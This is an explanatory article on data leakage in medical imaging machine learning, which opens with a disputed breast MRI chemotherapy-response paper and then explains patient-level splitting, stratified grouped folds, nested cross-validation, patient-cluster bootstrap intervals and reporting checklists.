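In the summer of 2023, a researcher helping to write a review of AI for breast MRI came across a 2018 paper on predicting how well breast cancer would respond to chemotherapy. Its network used only pre-treatment MRI scans from 141 patients and reached an AUROC of 0.98. That was surprising, because most studies had found at best a weak link between such scans and the response. The largest study in the researcher's literature search had 536 patients, and none of its image-only models reached an AUROC of 0.8.

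The 2018 team cut the scans into 3,107 slices, about 22 per patient, and gave all of a patient's slices the same label: no response, partial response or full response. They held out 20% of the data for testing but did not report whether this meant 20% of patients or of slices. The researcher suspected that they had split by slice, which would have let the network recognize patients instead of predicting their response. All five models in the paper scored 0.98, but they were tested on the same held-out data, so their agreement would not have exposed the problem.

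In September 2023, the researcher posted a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, but got no reply. Two emails to the corresponding author also got no reply. On 11 December, the researcher wrote to the journal, which was then named the *Journal of Digital Imaging*. Its editors investigated and left the paper unchanged, but invited the researcher to submit a letter.

To support the letter, the researcher tried both kinds of split on 9,332 slices from a public collection of breast MRI from Duke University. The slices came from 282 patients, 61 of whom had no remaining tumour after treatment. A ResNet-18 classified almost every test image correctly with a slice-level split, but with a patient-level split its AUROC was slightly below 0.5, no better than guessing. This makes the suspected error a plausible explanation for the 0.98, but, as the researcher acknowledges, it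 does not prove that the 2018 team made it.

Several senior colleagues co-signed the letter, and the journal published it in spring 2024, more than half a year after the first comment. By then, other publications had cited the 2018 paper 125 times, and its authors had still not responded. Only subscribers could read the letter, because open access would have cost the researcher $4,390.

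## How to build, check and report a split

One sentence stating whether the test set held 20% of the patients or 20% of the slices would have settled the doubts about the 2018 breast MRI paper. Researchers can avoid such doubts by making these decisions in order and recording each one:

1. State the intended use and what will be new to the model at that point, such as new patients or a new hospital.
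2. Choose the unit to keep together. For most diagnostic models it is the patient.
3. Link images that share a patient or are copies of each other, and treat each connected group as one unit.
4. Set aside the official test set, if there is one, and remove any training images linked to it.
5. Divide the remaining groups into folds, or into a training and a validation set, with similar class proportions.
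6. Fit everything else, from normalisation to the cut-off, without the test set.
7. Run the finished model on the test set once.

### Linking related images

Two images may belong in the same group even if they come from different patients and are not copies of each other. Suppose patient P has images 1 and 2, patient Q has images 3 and 4, and image 2 is a copy of image 3. If P goes to training and Q to the test set, each side will contain a copy of the same image, so all four images belong in one group. Asare grouped the Nickparvar brain tumour images this way, by known patient and by duplicate, to build a validation set. The largest groups are worth checking before splitting, because a loose duplicate search can put unrelated patients in the same group.

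When a group contains an official test image, removing the group's training images keeps the test set intact and the score comparable with other studies. However, this can shrink the training set considerably. In BRISC2025, 23.7% of the training images had a link to the test set.

### Balancing classes without dividing patients

Python programmers often split data with a function called `train_test_split`, which can balance classes but cannot keep a patient's images together. It belongs to scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, whose user guide covers the grouped alternatives in scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*. One of them, `StratifiedGroupKFold`, keeps groups whole while trying to give every fold the same class proportions. With patients as the groups, it works as follows:

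1. Count each patient's images in each class.
2. Sort the patients by how unequal these counts are, so that patients with many images of a single class come first.
3. Try the next patient in every fold and compute a score for each choice.
4. Keep the patient in the fold with the lowest score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every patient has a fold.

The score measures how unevenly the classes are spread:

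$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\operatorname{SD}_f\!\left(\frac{n_{fc}}{N_c}\right),$$

where *n*𝒻𝒸 is the number of images of class *c* in fold *f*, *N*𝒸 is the total for that class, *C* is the number of classes, and SD𝒻 is the standard deviation across folds. It is 0 when every fold has an equal share of every class. If two folds tie, the patient goes to the one with fewer images, according to the source code on GitVerse.

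Scikit-learn's reference page for *StratifiedGroupKFold* has an example with 17 samples in eight groups, split into three folds. The table works through this example, treating the groups as patients and the two classes as healthy and diseased images. The last three columns give each fold's running total of healthy + diseased images.

| Patient | Images | Goes to | Fold A | Fold B | Fold C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
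| 5 | 4 healthy | A | 4 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 3 | 3 diseased | B | 4 + 0 | 0 + 3 | 0 + 0 |
| 1 | 2 healthy | C | 4 + 0 | 0 + 3 | 2 + 0 |
| 2 | 2 diseased | C | 4 + 0 | 0 + 3 | 2 + 2 |
| 6 | 2 healthy | B | 4 + 0 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 2 |
| 8 | 2 healthy | C | 4 + 0 | 2 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 4 | 1 diseased | A | 4 + 1 | 2 + 3 | 4 + 2 |
| 7 | 1 healthy | B | 4 + 1 | 3 + 3 | 4 + 2 |

Patient 6, for example, goes to fold B because that gives the lowest score (0.147, compared with 0.217 in fold A and 0.190 in fold C).

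The share of diseased images is 20% in fold A, 50% in B and 33% in C, compared with 35% overall. Exact balance would need two diseased images in each fold, but patient 3 alone has three. No other assignment of whole patients to folds would spread either class more evenly.

The algorithm can also miss a perfect balance because it never moves a patient once placed. Suppose five diseased patients with 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 images are split into two folds. The algorithm puts the two patients with three images in different folds, the next two patients bring both folds to five images, and the last makes it seven against five. Putting the two patients with three images in the same fold would have given six images each. Shuffling doesn't help, because it only changes the order of patients whose class counts are equally uneven. With few patients, a researcher can compare all possible assignments, or use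 an optimiser as Howard and colleagues did for hospitals.

According to scikit-learn, stratification solves an engineering problem rather than a statistical one. It prevents folds from having no cases of a rare class, which would leave some metrics undefined. It also makes the folds more alike, so the spread of their scores understates the real uncertainty.

### Checking the split

The simplest check is to list the patients in each part and confirm that no patient appears in two. Counting the patients, images and classes in each part will reveal a badly unbalanced draw. A duplicate search can find copies that can't be detected from the identifiers. A classifier trained to tell the parts apart can reveal differences between them, and a model trained only on file information can reveal shortcuts within them.

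Even official folds need this check. The figshare brain tumour release stores its fold numbers in a separate file, and *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* had to assume that they followed the order of the image files. Under that assumption, none of the 233 patient identifiers appeared in more than one fold, which would be very unlikely if the order were wrong. The paper also saved its splits as lists of images and recorded a cryptographic hash of each list, so anyone who downloads a list can recompute the hash to check that it is unchanged.

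### What has to wait until after the split

Many steps before or during training use the data to determine something, such as which measurements are informative. In cross-validation, researchers must repeat these steps in each fold, using only that fold's training images.

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured how leakage affects measured performance in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They used four datasets of connectomes, which record how strongly different brain regions are connected. They trained ridge regressions, a simple kind of linear model, to predict age, the score on a reasoning test and the severity of attention problems. Their correct pipeline selected the most informative 5% of connections within each training fold. The table shows how the correlation between predicted and true values changed in one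 dataset of 424 to 605 young people when the team introduced one fault at a time.

| Fault | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pipeline, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Selecting connections on all the data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Repeating 20% of participants as if they were new people | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Splitting families between training and test | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
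| Correcting for scanning site on all the data | 0 to −0.01 | 0 to −0.01 | 0 to −0.01 |
| Removing the influence of background variables on all the data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Selecting features on all the data inflated performance the most, especially where the true signal was weakest. The correct pipeline could not predict attention problems at all, but the leaky one reached a correlation of 0.48, which a reader could easily mistake for a real finding. This agrees with Baygin and colleagues' experiment on pure noise. In a review that Rosenblatt and colleagues cite, 10 of 57 brain imaging studies may have reduced the number of features before splitting.

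Leakage through background variables lowered the score, so leakage doesn't always inflate results. Family overlap had little effect, partly because most participants had no relative in the data. In a twins-only sample from another of the datasets, family overlap raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04.

These are typical effects, and the effect in a single small study can be very different. When the team drew samples of 100 people, splitting families changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. The largest dataset, with nearly 8,000 participants, was also the least affected by leaky feature selection.

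A fault can also change what the model learned. The coefficients of models with leaky feature selection had a median correlation of 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the correct models, depending on the dataset and task. For family overlap, the median correlation was 0.79 to 0.94, so even a fault that barely affected the score changed the model somewhat.

The exact figures will not carry over to neural networks trained on images, but they help to rank the risks:

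- **Augmentation and oversampling** can cause large errors. Augmentation adds altered copies of images, and oversampling repeats images of a rare class. If a researcher repeats each rare image once before an 80/20 split, a test image from that class has an 80% chance that its copy is in the training set.
- **Feature selection** can also cause large errors. A network trained directly on pixels usually has no separate selection step, but many methods pass a chosen set of image measurements to a simpler classifier.
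- **The cut-off** can cause moderate ones. On the Kermany official test set, choosing it with the test labels would have raised balanced accuracy by an average of 8.3 points, as Vangala and colleagues found.
- **Normalisation statistics**, such as the average brightness of all images, probably cause small errors, because they carry only a few numbers from the test set into training. The site correction above is the closest measurement. Scaling each image by its own darkest and brightest pixel avoids the question entirely.

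A practical safeguard is to split the data before opening any images. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, first assigned their microscope images to training, validation and test sets using only a list of files. They altered images only during training and never stored the altered copies, so none could reach the test set.

Sherif, Elsayed and Deif (2026), in *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, show how to choose a cut-off without using the test set. Their dataset has an official test set of 739 patients, which they used once. They divided the other 3,354 patients into five grouped, stratified folds, so that every patient received a prediction from a model that had not trained on them. They used these predictions to correct the model's probabilities and choose the cut-off. The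 test set was a demanding check of the corrected probabilities and the cut-off, because 47.8% of its patients had a malignant nodule, compared with 26.1% of the other patients.

### Which design answers which question

| Design | What it estimates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Official test set | performance on the same cases that other studies used | one fixed sample, with any flaws it has |
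| Repeated patient-level cross-validation | performance on new patients from the same sources, and how much it varies with the draw | every split shares the dataset's flaws |
| Nested cross-validation | the same, including the effect of choosing settings | many training runs |
| Held-out hospital | performance at a hospital that supplied no training data | needs several hospitals with both classes |
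| Later time period | performance on future patients at the same hospitals | a short gap in time may reveal little change |
| External test set | performance of the finished model on separately collected data | patients and labels may differ in several ways at once |

Ordinary cross-validation gives too high a score when researchers also use it to choose settings, because the best settings probably scored well partly by chance. Nested cross-validation separates choosing settings from testing. An outer loop holds out one fold for testing, and an inner loop divides the remaining patients again to compare settings. The researcher retrains the model with the best settings on all the remaining patients, tests it once on the held-out fold, and repeats the process for every outer fold. Both loops must keep each patient's images in the same fold.

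With ten settings, five outer folds and four inner folds, nested cross-validation takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1) = 205 training runs, compared with 50 for ordinary cross-validation. That may be too many for a large network. Replacing the inner loop with one patient-level validation set per outer fold reduces the number to 50 but makes the choice of setting noisier. Either way, the best setting may differ between folds, so the result describes the whole procedure rather than a single model.

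To split data by time, the researcher trains the model on earlier years and tests it on later ones. If the model is meant for new patients, the researcher also has to remove anyone in the training data from the test set. This takes a separate step in scikit-learn because `TimeSeriesSplit`, its tool for time-ordered data, ignores patient groups.

Scores from different split designs can differ widely and still all be correct. In a public challenge to detect autism from brain scans, the best entries reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on the organisers' private test set but 0.72 on data from a hospital or research site added later, according to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (2026).

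Hua and Zhou found a much larger gap. Their images came from a single collection, so they simulated five laboratories by recolouring the tissue in five staining styles. Their method reached an average AUROC of 0.906 when they held out one style at a time, but every method they tested did no better than chance on 150 patients from other institutions. They attribute the failure mainly to differences in magnification, which change how much tissue each image shows. The simulated laboratories differed only in stain colour, so holding one out did not test whether a method could handle those differences.

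Results labelled "external" need checking too. Sherif and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.914 on a second thyroid dataset, but only after adapting the model to that dataset, and on a class-balanced validation subset. This estimates how well the model might perform at a new hospital after local adaptation, not how well it would perform without adaptation.

### When to redraw an official split

Redrawing a split is reasonable if the dataset has no official one, as with ChestX-ray14 at first, or if the official split has serious patient overlap, as with the older retinal OCT collection. If only the validation set is too small, as in the Kermany dataset, redrawing that set is enough. Low scores and unequal class proportions are poor reasons to replace an official test set. Balanced accuracy and AUROC can handle unequal proportions.

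Tejani and Klontzas recommend using established splits for public data because this makes results easier to compare with other studies. A team with a good reason for a new split can still report results on both. It should decide on the new split before seeing its score on the established one, train the same method with the same settings on each, and report the same metrics for both. Comparisons with earlier work should include only studies that used the same test images.

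Gündel and colleagues' ChestX-ray14 results could be reported in one sentence: "The average AUROC was 0.807 on the official test set and 0.841 on a new patient-level split." Readers can then compare 0.807 with other scores on the official test set and see how much the new split changed the result.

If the official test set contains copies of training images or patients who also appear in the training set, a score on the remaining images is also useful. However, the Nickparvar results showed that this score does not measure how much the leakage inflated the full score.

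### Confidence intervals that treat the patient as the unit

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new test sets from the existing one. A patient-cluster bootstrap draws whole patients instead of single images, because images of one patient are not independent. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* describes it in detail:

1. Save the model's prediction for every test image.
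2. Within each class, draw as many patients as the class contains, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Include all images of each drawn patient, and count them twice if the patient came up twice.
4. Compute the metric on these images. To compare two models, compute it for both on the same draw and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 5,000.
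6. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

In the earlier table of eight patients, patients 2, 3 and 4 have the disease, with two, three and one images. One draw might select patient 3 twice and patient 2 once, which gives eight diseased images. The draw from the five healthy patients might select patient 5 twice and patients 1, 7 and 8 once each, which gives 13 healthy images. The new test set has 21 images instead of the original 17, and patient 3's results count twice.

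The example also shows the method's weakness in small datasets. There are only ten different ways to draw three patients from three with replacement, so the interval provides little evidence about diseased patients in general, even with 5,000 resamples.

Drawing the same patients for both models makes a comparison more precise, because a difficult patient usually lowers both scores and most of that effect cancels out in the difference. The brain tumour team calculated its intervals for the effect of patient overlap this way.

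A confidence interval computed by resampling test patients covers uncertainty about which patients are in the test set. It leaves out variation between splits and between training runs because the predictions stay fixed, and only repeated runs can measure that variation. A claim about new hospitals would require resampling hospitals instead, and most studies have too few for a reliable interval.

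Some studies avoid the problem by giving each patient a single prediction. *Artifact-Controlled Multi-Vertebral Transfer Learning Ensemble for Patient-Level Three-Class Osteoporosis Screening* (2026) combines the images of four vertebrae per person and reports its results for 190 patients, not 760 images. This also matches how a doctor would use the model.

### Datasets without patient identifiers

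Hua and Zhou used a public collection of 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients with and without oral cancer, an average of 5.3 images per patient. The release does not record which images came from the same patient. They state that a patient-level split is impossible with these data and that they controlled only the leakage they could detect from the pixels.

They first looked for identical files and found 16 groups. In 14 of them, the same image was in both the "normal" and the "cancer" folder. The file numbers of these copies run in parallel, which suggests that someone copied a block of images into both folders when assembling the collection. A model trained on both copies learns from contradictory labels. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model learns the opposite of the test label, which could *lower* its score.

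Hua and Zhou next searched for near-duplicates, using a perceptual hash and the similarity of features from a pretrained network. Together with the identical files, the near-duplicates formed 31 groups covering 65 images. The original random assignment had split 26 of these groups across simulated laboratories. Hua and Zhou then removed the 28 images with contradictory labels, kept one copy of each identical pair that was left, and assigned the remaining 1,194 images by group.

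This deals with copies but hardly reduces patient overlap, because the 65 images in the detected groups make up only 5.3% of the collection. Hua and Zhou say that they cannot rule out overlap between patients, but it seems to be close to universal. They use about 64% of the images for training, so if patients contributed roughly equal numbers of images, about 99% of test images would still have another image of the same patient in the training set (1 − 0.36⁴·³).

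Researchers can sometimes recover which patient each image came from. File names may contain a patient code, the dataset's creators may still have a list, or the images may match an earlier release that had identifiers, as about an eighth of the Nickparvar test images did. If the files are numbered in the order the images were taken, holding out long consecutive runs should separate patients better than a random draw, though it doesn't guarantee that every patient's images stay on one side of the split.

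If none of this works, the dataset can still be used to train models or to roughly compare methods on the same split. An estimate of accuracy on new patients has to come from another dataset with patient identifiers, and the paper should state that the same patients may appear in both its training and test sets.

### Reporting rules

Tejani and Klontzas present the 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging studies. Under this update, researchers should give the level of the split, such as patient or image, in the abstract. In the methods section, they should explain how they assigned the data, what proportion went to each part and why, and whether the parts differ systematically. Separate items cover the level at which the parts are disjoint and the characteristics of the patients in each part.

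*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. According to its glossary, evaluation data should represent the people for whom the model is meant and share no participants with the data used to train the model, tune it or choose between versions. Applied strictly, the rule on participants would exclude a sound test of a model that follows known patients over time, so a study of that kind should explain why it departs from the rule.

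The IMDRF principles described earlier go further than this definition, because they also cover dependence through shared hospitals and data acquisition.

A study can score well on a reporting checklist overall and still omit the most important information. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026) reviews models that detect disease around dental implants. The studies met 73% of the CLAIM checklist items on average, and every study met at least 67%. But none described the patients in each part of the data or tested a model on external data. CLAIM's developers did not design it as a scoring system.

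A paper that gives the following details lets a reader judge the split without asking its authors:

- the intended use, and what is new in the test set: patients, hospitals or time period
- the unit of the split, stated in the abstract
- the exact dataset version, and whether the split is official or new
- the reason for any new split, with the official score beside the new one
- the number of patients, images and cases of each class in every part
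- the method for finding copies, its threshold, and how often it raises false alarms on clean data
- a downloadable list of the images in each part
- which data the researchers used for feature selection, normalisation, model choice and the cut-off
- how many splits and random seeds they tried, and how often they ran a model on the test set
- confidence intervals based on patients
- any overlap that they could not check
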